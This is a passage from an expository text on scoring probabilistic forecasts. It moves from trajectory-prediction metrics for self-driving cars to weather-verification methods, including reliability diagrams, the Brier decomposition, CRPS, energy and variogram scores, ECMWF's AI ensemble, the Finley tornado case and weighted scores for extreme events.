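There are good reasons for these metrics. Each recorded scene has only one outcome, but several futures were reasonable beforehand. A predictor that forecasts both a left turn and a right turn should not lose points for the turn the driver didn't make. Plain ADE penalises that forecast, which Montali and colleagues give as the reason for its limited value. The simplest solution is to count only the closest path, as minADE does. *CoverNet* (Phan-Minh, Grigore and colleagues, 2019) uses minADE to judge predictors in scenes with several plausible actions. It adds a hit rate, the counterpart of the miss rate, to show whether a forecast was close enough to be useful for planning.

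Coverage also matters for safety because a planner cannot avoid a path that is missing from the forecast. A low miss rate shows that the path taken was usually near one of the six forecast paths. The distance to the nearest sample is also easy to compute, and it gives some information about the whole path. Thiede and Brahma note that a predictor that only produces samples has no readily available density, and that estimating one for a whole path is infeasible for all but the shortest forecasts. They recommend reporting the distance together with the log-likelihood of the position at each time step, which needs a density in only two dimensions.

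A deeper defence of minFDE is that the six paths are meant as a summary of a probability distribution, not the full distribution, so they need a different kind of score. Absolute error, for example, is a bad score for the probability of a yes-or-no event but a good one for a forecast of the median. Similarly, minFDE is a sound score for choosing the six endpoints that leave the smallest average error, and no one can choose them better than a forecaster who knows the true distribution.

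Knoche and colleagues therefore propose training predictors on the log score, and only afterwards computing from the resulting distribution the six paths and confidences that suit each benchmark. The leaderboards could stay as they are, and a predictor with a better distribution would tend to do better on all of them. The distortions would then affect only the benchmark entry, not the forecast that the car uses.

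This defence of the metrics themselves is convincing, but it depends on that separation. A network trained directly on the distance to the closest path never learns the distribution from which the summary was supposed to come. The planner then receives six paths chosen to keep the average error small, but it needs paths and probabilities chosen with harm in mind. The two lists differ in the example of the swerving car.

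The benchmarks also over-represent rare manoeuvres. Wilson and colleagues selected unusual and difficult situations to encourage methods that stay safe in rare events instead of improving the average over "easy miles", and Waymo picks road users whose behaviour is interesting. This selection gives rare manoeuvres more influence on the score, but a predictor perfectly calibrated on such scenes would expect too many sudden turns on an ordinary street. Even a strictly proper score on these benchmarks would therefore not establish that its probabilities were right for the road.

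## How weather services check probability forecasts

Weather services issue probabilities every day for thousands of places and soon learn what happened. Meteorologists have developed tools for comparing these forecasts with the outcomes. Each tool detects some errors and misses others, so forecasters use several together. Most of the tools also work for forecasts of human behaviour with little change.

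### Fifty runs and one outcome

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere, called the analysis. The analysis is never exact, and small errors in it grow into large ones within days. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) accounts for this by running its physics-based model 50 times, starting each run from a slightly different state and adding random disturbances along the way. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. If 15 of the 50 members predict rain in a town, the forecast probability of rain there is 30%.

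Twenty sampled futures for a pedestrian are an ensemble in the same sense, and in both cases only one outcome occurs. The spread of the members is not guaranteed to be right, because it depends on the size of the disturbances scientists chose in a physics ensemble and on the training in a predictor. Only comparing many forecasts with their outcomes can show whether the members are too close together or too far apart.

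### Three senses of "good"

In a 1993 essay, which *Forecast verification* summarises, the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency means the forecast matches the forecaster's best judgement. Quality means it matches what happened. Value means it helps someone make a better decision.

Proper scoring rules protect consistency because they give forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they believe. Six paths chosen to minimise minFDE would not be consistent, even if the network behind them had learned the true distribution. A forecast can also have high quality but little value, or the reverse. *Forecast verification* gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is high in quality but of little use. Its opposite example is a model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but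 in the wrong spots. That forecast would score poorly on most standard measures, yet it could be very valuable to a forecaster who has to write a public warning. A forecast that parked cars will stay parked is like the Sahara forecast, and many such forecasts can make a predictor look excellent.

### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram tests calibration directly. The checker sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability, such as 0–5%, 5–15% and 15–25%, and calculates how often the event occurred in each bin. The diagram plots this observed frequency against the forecast probability. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the probabilities were too high. A histogram beside the curve shows the number of forecasts in each bin, which indicates how sharp the forecasts are and how much to trust each point.

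ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, a guide for users, explains a diagram of rain forecasts made six days ahead. Over three months, when the ensemble gave a 20% probability of more than 1 mm in a day, that much rain fell about 20% of the time. When it gave 90%, that much rain fell only 60% of the time. For more than 20 mm, forecasts of 90% came true 80% of the time, but there were so few of them that, according to the guide, the figure deserves very little confidence.

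The guide describes a common pattern in which the curve is shallower than the diagonal and crosses it near the event's long-run frequency. Such forecasts are overconfident, because their high probabilities are too high and their low ones are too low. ECMWF advises users to correct for this even when the curve departs only slightly from the diagonal. For a car, the dangerous errors are the low probabilities that are too low. An action threshold of 0.001 falls well within the lowest bin of a weather diagram, so engineers would have to divide that bin much more finely and then find enough events to fill the smaller bins.

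### Splitting the Brier score

A reliability diagram shows calibration but gives no overall grade, and a Brier score gives a grade without saying what earned it. Murphy connected the two in 1973. Suppose that n_k of the N forecasts gave the probability p_k, that the event followed in a fraction f_k of those cases, and that f is its frequency over all the cases. Then

Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k (p_k − f_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k (f_k − f)² + f(1 − f).

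The first term, reliability, is the average squared distance between the points of the reliability diagram and the diagonal, so a large value is bad despite the name. The second, resolution, measures how far the forecasts separate occasions with different event frequencies, and a larger value lowers the penalty. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the event.

Take 100 days. On 50 of them the forecast was 10% and rain fell on 10, a frequency of 20%. On the other 50 the forecast was 70% and rain fell on 30, or 60%. Rain fell on 40% of all the days, so

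- reliability = 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.01
- resolution = 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.04
- uncertainty = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

and the Brier score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21. A forecaster who learned to say 20% and 60% instead would remove the reliability term and score 0.20. Any further improvement would need better information about which days are wet.

The split explains why the sharper predictor in the earlier example of a million kerbside encounters improved the Brier score by only 2.4%. Its reliability term was zero and its resolution was 0.000024, but the uncertainty term, which no predictor can change, was 0.000999. Reliability and resolution are therefore more useful than the total score for comparing predictors of rare events. The formula is exact only when the forecasts take a limited number of values. If the probabilities are continuous, the checker has to group them, and the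 result depends somewhat on the grouping.

### Skill against a reference

Since a Brier score means little by itself, meteorologists compare the forecast with a simple reference:

skill = (reference score − forecast score) / (reference score − perfect score).

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, the reference forecast has a skill of 0, and anything worse than the reference has negative skill. The usual references are climatology, which is the long-run frequency, and persistence, which is a forecast that current conditions will continue. For the 100 days, a constant forecast of 40% scores 0.24, so the skill is (0.24 − 0.21)/0.24 = 12.5%. For a pedestrian, the persistence forecast would be that she keeps walking at the same speed and in the same direction.

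A poorly chosen reference can make forecasts appear more skilful than they are. Suppose that it rains on 90% of days in one town and 10% in another, and that the forecaster always reports each town's own frequency. The Brier score is 0.09 in both towns. A checker who pools the towns and uses the overall frequency of 50% as the reference, which scores 0.25, will find a skill of 64%, even though the forecasts don't distinguish one day from another in either town. Similarly, if an evaluator pooled pedestrian crossings with motorways, a predictor that had learned only to tell them apart would seem to have impressive skill.

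*Verification*, a survey of these methods by Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), adds that a skill score can be improper even when it is calculated from a proper score. *Forecast verification* warns that the Brier skill score is unstable on small data sets and that rarer events need larger samples.

### What a forecast saves its users

Relative economic value measures the third of Murphy's senses in which a forecast can be good. It uses the cost-loss rule, in which a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L. The rule is applied to a whole record of forecasts, and the total expense is compared with two others. The first is the expense of always or never taking the precaution, whichever is cheaper, which is the best a user can do without forecasts. The second is the expense with perfect forecasts.

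value = (expense without forecasts − expense with the forecast) / (expense without forecasts − expense with perfect forecasts)

With r for the ratio C/L, s for the base rate, H for the share of events caught and F for the false alarm rate, this becomes

value = [min(r, s) − rF(1 − s) − rHs − (1 − H)s] / [min(r, s) − rs].

*Forecast verification* includes an invented year of yes-or-no rain forecasts. Rain fell on 82 of the 120 days with a "yes" forecast and on 23 of the days with a "no". A user who follows these forecasts pays for 120 precautions and suffers 23 losses, while a user with perfect forecasts pays for 105 precautions and suffers no losses. The expenses below are in units of L.

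| C/L | Without forecasts | With the forecasts | With perfect forecasts | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18.3 | 29.0 | 5.3 | −0.83 |
| 0.10 | 36.5 | 35.0 | 10.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.288 | 105.0 | 57.6 | 30.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 105.0 | 83.0 | 52.5 | 0.42 |
| 0.70 | 105.0 | 107.0 | 73.5 | −0.06 |

The value peaks for users whose ratio equals the base rate, which here is 105 days in 365. Users with a ratio below about 0.09 would do better to ignore the forecasts and take the precaution every day, because their losses on 23 unprotected days exceed the cost of all the needless precautions.

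Calibrated probabilities largely solve this problem. Someone with a C/L of 0.05 who acts whenever the probability exceeds 5% can expect to do at least as well as without forecasts. Evaluators therefore plot relative value against C/L for the whole range of users. A car that slows at a probability of 0.001 is at the far left of this plot, where forecasts that suit most other users can be worse than no forecast.

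A related plot, the relative operating characteristic (ROC), shows the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. An area of 1 under the curve means perfect discrimination, and 0.5 means none. In ECMWF's example forecasts of whether temperatures in Europe will be among the coldest third, the area falls from 0.859 for the first week to 0.593 for the fifth. Like Waymo's mAP, the ROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it would be the same if they were all ten times too low.

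### Where the outcome falls among the members

The tools so far apply to yes-or-no events. For a quantity such as temperature, the rank histogram tests the whole ensemble at once. The checker sorts the 50 forecast temperatures from lowest to highest, which leaves 51 slots where the observed temperature can fall: below them all, between two neighbours, or above them all. If the observation behaves like one more draw from the distribution the forecasts came from, each slot is equally likely. The checker records the slot on each of many days and plots how often each one occurs.

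A U-shaped histogram means that the outcome lands too often in or near the outermost slots, so the ensemble is too narrow. A dome means that the ensemble is too wide. A slope indicates bias, and the forecasts are too low if the counts rise towards the high ranks. Even with a perfect ensemble of 50, the outcome should fall outside the ensemble's range 2 times in 51, or about 4% of the time. With six random samples of a pedestrian's speed, the figure is 2 in 7, so she would walk faster or slower than all of them about 29% of the time even if the forecast were perfect.

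A flat histogram does not prove calibration, because opposite errors can cancel. Suppose a three-member ensemble forecasts walking speeds, so each observed speed falls into one of four slots. For adults, the shares from the slowest slot to the fastest are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, so the forecasts are too fast. For children, the shares are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, so the forecasts are too slow. With equal numbers of adults and children, each slot receives 25% and the histogram is flat, although the forecasts are biased for both groups. An ensemble drawn at random from past outcomes also gives a flat histogram, although it is as uninformative as a constant forecast of the base rate.

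Small samples can also hide flaws in forecasts. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulated five forecasters, one of whom knew the true distribution. With 1,000 forecasts, the histograms clearly showed a flaw only in the worst forecaster, while a million forecasts also revealed two others whose distributions had the wrong shape.

A quicker check compares the average spread of an ensemble's members with the average error of their mean. The two should match in a well-calibrated ensemble. Forecasters call an ensemble underdispersive if the spread is smaller than the error and overdispersive if it is larger.

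### One score for the whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades a forecast of a single quantity. For any threshold, such as 15 °C, the forecast gives a probability that the temperature will be at or below it, and that probability has a Brier score. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all possible thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability of a value up to x, y is the outcome, and the second term is 1 if y ≤ x and 0 otherwise. The result is in degrees. For a single forecast without any spread, it equals the absolute error, so it can compare an ensemble with an ordinary forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel call it the most popular scoring rule in meteorology for real-valued quantities.

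For an ensemble, the CRPS equals the average distance from the members to the outcome, minus half the average distance between members. Suppose three members forecast 10, 12 and 17 °C and the outcome is 15 °C. The distances to the outcome are 5, 3 and 2, which average 3.33. The distances between members are 2, 5 and 7. Their average over all nine ordered pairs, including the three that match a member with itself, is 3.11. The CRPS is therefore 3.33 − 3.11/2 ≈ 1.78 °C, slightly better than the 2 °C error of the members' mean, 13 °C.

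The self-pairs always have a distance of zero, so they make the average distance between members too small. A small ensemble then gets its best expected score by being too narrow. With only one member, the spread term vanishes and the best forecast is the median, which is the flaw that makes plain ADE improper. The "fair" version of the CRPS averages over only the six pairs of different members, which gives 3.33 − 2.33 = 1.00 °C. Its expected score is best when the members behave like draws from the true distribution, even with only two members.

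Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen also tested how well the scores ranked their five forecasters. On 1,000 cases, the CRPS ranked a forecaster with the wrong type of distribution above one with the right type and slightly wrong settings. The log score ranked them correctly. Even with a million cases, the differences were often not statistically significant. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen therefore recommend that evaluators use several scores and always give confidence intervals.

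### Storm tracks and dependence

The energy score, which Shahroudi and colleagues recommend for sampled paths, extends the CRPS to positions, maps and other outcomes with several coordinates. It keeps the formula and replaces differences with straight-line distances:

energy score = (1/K) Σ |x_k − y| − (1/2K²) Σ Σ |x_j − x_k|.

Suppose three ensemble members place the centre of a storm at (0, 0), (30, 0) and (0, 40), in kilometres east and north of a port, and it arrives at (30, 40). Their distances from the outcome are 50, 40 and 30 km, which average 40 km. The distances between members are 30, 40 and 50 km, which average 26.7 km over the nine ordered pairs, counting each member paired with itself. The energy score is the first average minus half the second, or 40 − 13.3 = 26.7 km, and lower scores are better. An ensemble that confidently placed all its members at the average position of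 these three, (10, 13.3), would score 33.3 km, which is worse because it has no spread to subtract. If the storm had arrived at that average position, the second ensemble would have scored 0 and the first 9.7 km, so the comparison needs many storms.

The energy score is strictly proper, but in practice it can be insensitive to errors in how the coordinates depend on each other. For example, suppose each of two wind farms has a 10% chance of standing still tomorrow. The chance that both stand still is 10% if they always have the same wind, but 1% if their winds are independent. A grid operator who relies on the 1% figure when the true chance is 10% will be short of power ten times as often as planned.

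For quantities that follow bell curves, the energy score only slightly penalises a forecast that gets their correlation wrong. In *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, Pinson and Tastu (2013) compared a perfect forecast of two perfectly correlated quantities with one that had the right mean and variance for each but treated them as independent. The expected score of the second was only 7.4% worse. The penalty rises with the number of quantities but stays below 15%. It is smaller for less extreme mistakes, and predicting a correlation of 0.4 when the true value is 0.8 worsens the score by under 2%. Sampling noise can easily hide a difference that small, and reducing the noise takes a lot of computation. Pinson and Tastu needed over 12 hours on eight processor cores to score a year of hourly forecasts with 645 coordinates, using only ten samples for each.

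Evaluators therefore use the variogram score beside it. This score compares the differences between coordinates in the forecast with those in the outcome. If y_i and y_j are two coordinates of the outcome and x_i and x_j are the same coordinates of a member, then

variogram score = Σ w_ij (|y_i − y_j|^p − average of |x_i − x_j|^p)²,

where the sum runs over the pairs, the weights w are often larger for coordinates that are close together, and the power p is commonly 0.5. For the two farms with identical winds, |y_1 − y_2| is zero every day. A forecast with the right dependence gets a perfect score of zero. One that treats the winds as independent, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, predicts an average difference of 1.13 and, with p = 1, gets a penalty of 1.27 for that pair.

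The variogram score misses errors that shift every value by the same amount. Adding 5 metres per second to every member at both farms doesn't change the differences between the farms, so the score stays the same. This makes it proper but not strictly proper. The energy score detects that kind of error easily, so the two work well as a pair.

Values at successive moments can also depend on each other, as positions along a path do. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulated a quantity at ten moments in a row, with ensembles that had the right distribution at each moment but the wrong correlation between moments. A rank histogram for any single moment would have looked flat. When they combined the ranks from all ten, the error became visible, but a wrong spread at each moment could have produced a similar histogram.

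### Networks trained on the scores themselves

Neural networks now make some of the best weather forecasts, and forecasters check them with the same tools. The first generation learned by minimising squared error. That rule penalises a misplaced storm twice, once where it was forecast and once where it struck, so the networks learned to blur storms in forecasts further ahead. Forecasting the average of a pedestrian waiting and crossing is the same error. Ensembles built from these weather networks tended to have too little spread.

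Lang and colleagues at ECMWF trained a network on a proper score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Several copies of the network start from the same weather, each with different random noise, and forecast the next six hours. The training software computes the CRPS of this small ensemble against the analysis of what happened, then adjusts the network to lower it. The score is an "almost fair" CRPS, 95% fair and 5% ordinary, because under the purely fair version, if all the members but one match the outcome exactly, the remaining member can take any value without affecting the score. The high-resolution network was trained with only two members at a time, but it can generate as many as its users want.

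Lang and colleagues compared a new model, trained on a proper score, with ECMWF's physics ensemble over eight months of 2024, using 50 members and forecasts of up to 15 days. The new model's scores were 5–20% better for most quantities in the lower and middle atmosphere, but could be worse higher up. Its forecasts did not blur. Outside the tropics, however, it was overdispersive for several quantities, meaning that its members spread more widely than its errors justified. For the pressure pattern about 5 km up, its spread matched its error less well than the physics ensemble's did. The likely cause was the starting states, whose disturbances ECMWF had enlarged to give the physics model enough spread. The new model made smaller errors and did not need the enlarged disturbances. Training on a proper score had not guaranteed calibration once the inputs changed, and it would not guarantee calibration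 for a predictor moved to a different set of sensors either.

The CRPS at single points also does not test the pattern between points. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, demonstrated this with sine waves in random positions. At any one point, long waves and short waves take the same values equally often, so a forecast with the wrong wavelength gets the same CRPS as one with the right wavelength. They therefore separate each map into broad features and fine detail and score the two separately. In the weather model, this removed spurious ripples from the maps and left the usual scores unchanged. ECMWF adopted a multi-scale loss in the version of its AI ensemble that went live on 12 May 2026.

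*On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models to scale-aware scoring* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) compares a model trained on the CRPS with one trained on the energy score of the whole globe and another trained mainly on energy scores of small neighbourhoods. Their skill was broadly similar, though in the tropics the neighbourhood model did somewhat better and the global model somewhat worse. The choice between these proper scores seems to matter less for accuracy than for the realism of each individual forecast.

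### What the centres publish about themselves

ECMWF put its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, into operation on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). It runs 51 forecasts at a time alongside the physics ensemble, and ECMWF publishes comparisons of the two, including where the AI does worse. In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier report that the AI models' errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller than the physics model's. The AI models also place tropical cyclones more accurately, but they make the storms too weak, so their intensity errors are generally larger. Someone deciding whether to evacuate a coast needs to know both, but an average over all weather would hide the larger intensity errors. The same report includes the observation by ECMWF's Technical Advisory Committee that the ensemble's forecasts of cyclone positions had gone from underdispersive (too closely grouped) to overdispersive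 (too spread out).

The results also depend on which data the checker treats as the truth. According to ECMWF, AIFS ENS can look less skilful than the physics ensemble in the first days of a forecast when the checker compares both with the physics model's own analysis. This gap disappears when the checker uses measurements from weather stations and balloons instead. Recorded human movement poses a similar problem, because a pedestrian's "actual" path is usually an estimate by the tracking software.

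ECMWF publishes current reliability diagrams for its forecasts 4, 6 and 10 days ahead. Its user guide describes the forecast for European rainfall four to six months ahead as "not reliable at all" and tells users not to rely on it except in unusual circumstances.

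## Why rare and extreme outcomes are hard to score

Meteorologists had trouble scoring forecasts of rare events almost as soon as they began to check their forecasts. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast tornadoes for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. He stated, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each district favoured a tornado, and afterwards counted how often he had been right. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes the argument that followed and gives Finley's results for those three months.

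| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. He correctly forecast a tornado 28 times and no tornado 2,680 times. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

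Yet Finley's forecasts were useful, even though counting correct forecasts ranked them below useless ones. By the cost-loss rule, someone who never takes precautions suffers 51 losses, while someone who follows Finley pays for 100 precautions and suffers 23 losses. Following him is cheaper than never taking precautions if a precaution costs less than 28% of the loss, and cheaper than always taking them if it costs more than about 0.9%.

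### The replies to Finley

Gilbert proposed leaving out the correct forecasts of "no tornado", which are easy to make. He divided the hits by the number of cases in which a tornado was forecast or occurred, which gives 28/123 = 0.228. Meteorologists now call this the threat score. Some hits are luck, since 100 warnings issued at random would have correctly forecast about 1.8 of the 51 tornadoes. Gilbert's second score subtracts these lucky hits from the numerator and the denominator, which lowers the score to 0.216.

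The philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted the false alarm rate from the hit rate, which gives Finley 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523. A forecaster who always warns and one who never warns both score 0. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed a measure that gives Finley 0.142. In 1888 he also corrected Finley's own percentage for chance, which gives 0.355, but he wrote that removing chance from such mixed percentages "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". Forecasters still use the corrected percentage, under the name Heidke skill score.

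The same 2,803 forecasts therefore score from 0.14 to 0.52, depending on how the formula treats misses, false alarms and luck. Another common measure, the odds ratio, is about 45. It divides the odds of a tornado after a warning, 28 to 72, by the odds without one, 23 to 2,680. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, wrongly interprets this ratio as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit, although only 28 of the 100 warnings were hits.

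### Scores that fade as the event gets rarer

*The extreme dependency score* (Stephenson, Casati and colleagues, 2008) examines what happens to these measures as the base rate falls towards zero. Forecasters usually catch a smaller share of the more extreme events, so the analysis assumes that the hit rate falls as a power of the base rate. It also assumes that the number of warnings stays in proportion to the number of events.

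The table below applies this model to a forecaster who issues exactly as many warnings as there are events and whose hit rate is the fifth root of the base rate. That is roughly how quickly the hit rate fell in the paper's example, six years of rain forecasts for Eskdalemuir in Scotland.

| Base rate | Share correct | Threat score | Peirce's score | Odds ratio | Extreme dependency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
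| 10% | 92.6% | 0.46 | 0.59 | 40 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 98.8% | 0.25 | 0.39 | 108 | 0.67 |
| 0.1% | 99.85% | 0.14 | 0.25 | 447 | 0.67 |
| 0.01% | 99.98% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 2,238 | 0.67 |

As an event becomes rarer, a forecaster's share of correct forecasts and odds ratio move towards the values for a perfect forecaster, while its threat score and Peirce's score move towards the values for no skill. Nearly every forecasting system shows these trends, so they are not informative.

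The last column is the measure that Stephenson and colleagues proposed instead. With H for the hit rate and s for the base rate, it is

extreme dependency score = 2 ln s / ln(Hs) − 1.

It measures how fast the hit rate falls, so it can settle at a different value for each system. Random warnings score 0 and perfect ones score 1.

This score has flaws of its own. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, criticise it for being easy to hedge. The formula contains no false alarms, so a forecaster who warns every time has H = 1 and gets a perfect score. It also depends on the base rate. In their example, a system catches 55% of events and raises false alarms on 5% of the other occasions. It scores 0.59 when the base rate is 10% and 0.34 when it is 30%, although the system hasn't changed. They replace the base rate in the formula with the false alarm rate F:

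extremal dependence index = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H).

The system now scores 0.67 at both base rates, and Finley scores 0.72.

These measures are for yes-or-no warnings. An engineer could apply them to a car by counting how often it slowed for people who then stepped out, but the result would depend on both the predictor's probabilities and the planner's threshold for acting. Checking the probabilities themselves requires a different kind of score, and rare events create another problem for it.

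### The forecaster's dilemma

People rarely evaluate a forecast until something has gone wrong. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila, and three years later a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists won their appeal in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to introduce the general problem that, if people judge forecasts only after disasters, a forecaster's best strategy is to predict disaster every time.

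Their simulation shows how strong the effect is. Each of 10,000 outcomes is the sum of a part that a forecaster could know in advance and a part that nobody could. Both parts follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances of 1/3 and 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows the first part and forecasts it. A second forecaster knows neither part and always forecasts 0, the long-run average. The third, the extremist, knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives the mean absolute error of each forecaster.

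| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Over all outcomes, the extremist's error is nearly four times that of the perfect forecaster, but on the largest 5% the extremist wins.

This happens because very large outcomes are mostly bad luck. The largest 5% of outcomes average about 2.06, but the knowable part of them averages only 0.69, about a third. The perfect forecasts therefore fall short by about 1.4, while the extremist's forecasts average 3.19 and overshoot by only about 1.1.

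The problem remains when all three forecasters report full probability distributions. Over all cases, the CRPS ranks them correctly, with 0.46 for the perfect forecaster and 2.05 for the extremist (lower is better). But on the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist again scores better than the perfect forecaster, with 0.79 against 0.96. The same reversal occurs with the log score.

Lerch and colleagues also varied how much of the outcome was predictable. When nearly all of it was, the perfect forecaster scored best even on the extreme cases. The dilemma therefore matters most where prediction is hard, as it often is for what a pedestrian will do in the next few seconds.

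### Sorting by forecast and sorting by outcome

Suppose a predictor is perfectly calibrated for 1,000 pedestrians at kerbs. It gives 900 of them a 1% probability of stepping out and the other 100 a 20% probability. Nine people in the first group step out, and 20 in the second.

An evaluator who sorts the cases by forecast finds that people stepped out in 9 of 900 cases and 20 of 100, exactly matching the forecasts of 1% and 20%. Sorting by outcome makes these correct forecasts look wrong. The 29 people who stepped out had an average forecast of 14%, which seems far too low, while the average for the 971 who waited was about 2.6%, which seems too high because none of them stepped out.

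In *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, Tichy (2023) explains the same effect with a supermarket example. Among the items that sold no units on a given day, every forecast was too high, because a forecast of average sales can't be below zero. Among the day's best sellers, most forecasts were too low, because high sales on any one day are partly luck. A manager who demands that forecasts match sales in both groups is asking the forecaster to exaggerate. Tichy advises grouping items by their forecast sales and comparing each group's average forecast with its average sales.

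Sorting cases by forecast, as a reliability diagram does, is safe because calibration means that an event happens as often as forecast among cases given the same forecast. Calibration does not fix the average forecast among cases with the same outcome, which also depends on how many low-risk and high-risk cases there were. With 9,000 low-risk pedestrians instead of 900, the average forecast for those who stepped out would drop from 14% to about 4.5%, without any change in the predictor's quality.

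Evaluators can also sort forecasts by anything they could have known at the time, such as the time of day or whether the pedestrian was a child. *Forecast verification* suggests splitting samples by season, by region or by the intensity of the observations. Splitting by season or region is harmless, but splitting by observed intensity is sorting by outcome. Waymo's mAP, which groups road users by the manoeuvre they made, has the same weakness, and so does judging a self-driving car only by its crashes.

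Sorting forecasts by outcome is still useful for measuring how well they separate events from non-events. The hit rate uses only the cases in which the event happened, so constant warnings would make it perfect. Evaluators therefore need to report the false alarm rate with it, as in Peirce's score.

### How a weight of 50 turns 1% into 34%

A less drastic idea is to keep all the cases and count the dangerous ones more heavily. Suppose that an evaluator multiplies the Brier score by a weight w whenever the pedestrian steps out. If the true probability is p and the report is q, the expected penalty is

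wp(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Setting its slope in q to zero gives the best report,

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

If an event has a true probability of 1% and a squared-error score gives 50 times the weight to cases where it occurs, the forecast with the lowest expected penalty is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.99), or about 34%. Its expected penalty is 0.33, compared with 0.49 for the honest forecast of 1%. Weighting the log score in the same way gives the same best forecast.

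| Weight on the event | Best report if the truth is 1% | Best report if the truth is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9% | 1% |
| 50 | 34% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 50% |

Lerch and colleagues take the general result from earlier work by Gneiting and Ranjan. It holds for any proper score and any outcome. If the true density is g(y) and the score is multiplied by a weight w(y), the best density to report is proportional to w(y)g(y). Judging forecasts only after disasters gives every other outcome a weight of zero, so the best report is that disaster is certain.

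Engineers can introduce such a weight by accident. If they put 50 copies of every recording in which someone steps out into a predictor's training data, the network learns to overestimate the probability of stepping out. The copies multiply the odds by 50, so in principle someone who knows the weight can correct the forecast by dividing the odds by it. A weight based on information available beforehand doesn't cause this distortion. If every scene near a school counts 50 times, whatever the children do, the honest report still has the best expected score in each scene.

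### Putting the weight on thresholds

A proper score can still emphasise extreme values if the weight does not depend on the outcome. The CRPS is a sum of Brier scores over all thresholds, and the threshold-weighted CRPS gives some of those thresholds more weight than others:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Each Brier score in the sum is proper, and the weights don't depend on the outcome, so the total is proper too. In the simulation, Lerch and colleagues counted only thresholds above 1.64. This ranked the forecasters correctly again, with the perfect forecaster scoring 0.018, the long-run average 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

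An ensemble is simple to score when only thresholds above some level count. The evaluator raises every forecast and outcome below that level to the level itself, then computes the ordinary CRPS. Suppose only gusts above 25 metres per second matter and three members forecast 15, 20 and 30. These become 25, 25 and 30. If the gust reaches 28, the average distance to the outcome is 2.67 and half the average distance between members is 1.11, so the score is 1.56. If the gust reaches only 18, which also becomes 25, the score is 0.56. This penalty for a false alarm on a quiet day prevents a forecaster from winning by always predicting disaster.

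The score ignores differences between values below the threshold. Changing the members at 15 and 20 to 5 and 24 would not change the score, so it is proper but not strictly proper. Evaluators can avoid this by using a weight that rises gradually and is never zero, or by adding the weighted score to the ordinary one.

*Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) compares the threshold-weighted CRPS with another proper score, the outcome-weighted CRPS. When the outcome exceeds the threshold, the outcome-weighted CRPS scores only the part of the forecast beyond the threshold, rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1. It tests how severe the forecaster expected an extreme event to be, but not how likely, so evaluators have to add a separate score for the probability. It is also undefined if no ensemble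 member exceeds the threshold, which is common for rare events. For high-impact weather, Allen and colleagues prefer the threshold-weighted CRPS or a closely related score.

Concentrating on the extremes also discards evidence. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster's ordinary CRPS is about 20% better than that of the long-run average, but its threshold-weighted score is only about 5% better. Lerch and colleagues tested how often different scores could tell a true bell curve from a wrong distribution with heavier tails, using samples that contained about five extreme values on average. For the most extreme thresholds, the ordinary log score detected the difference much more often than the weighted scores did. The Neyman-Pearson lemma explains why. When one of two candidate distributions is true, the most powerful test compares the likelihoods they give to all of the data, as the log score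 does.

In practice neither candidate is likely to be exactly right, and the one that is better in ordinary conditions may be worse at the extremes. A weighted score is useful because it compares them in the conditions where the user's decisions depend on the forecast, but it does not make up for having few extreme cases.

### Why no score can guarantee the tail

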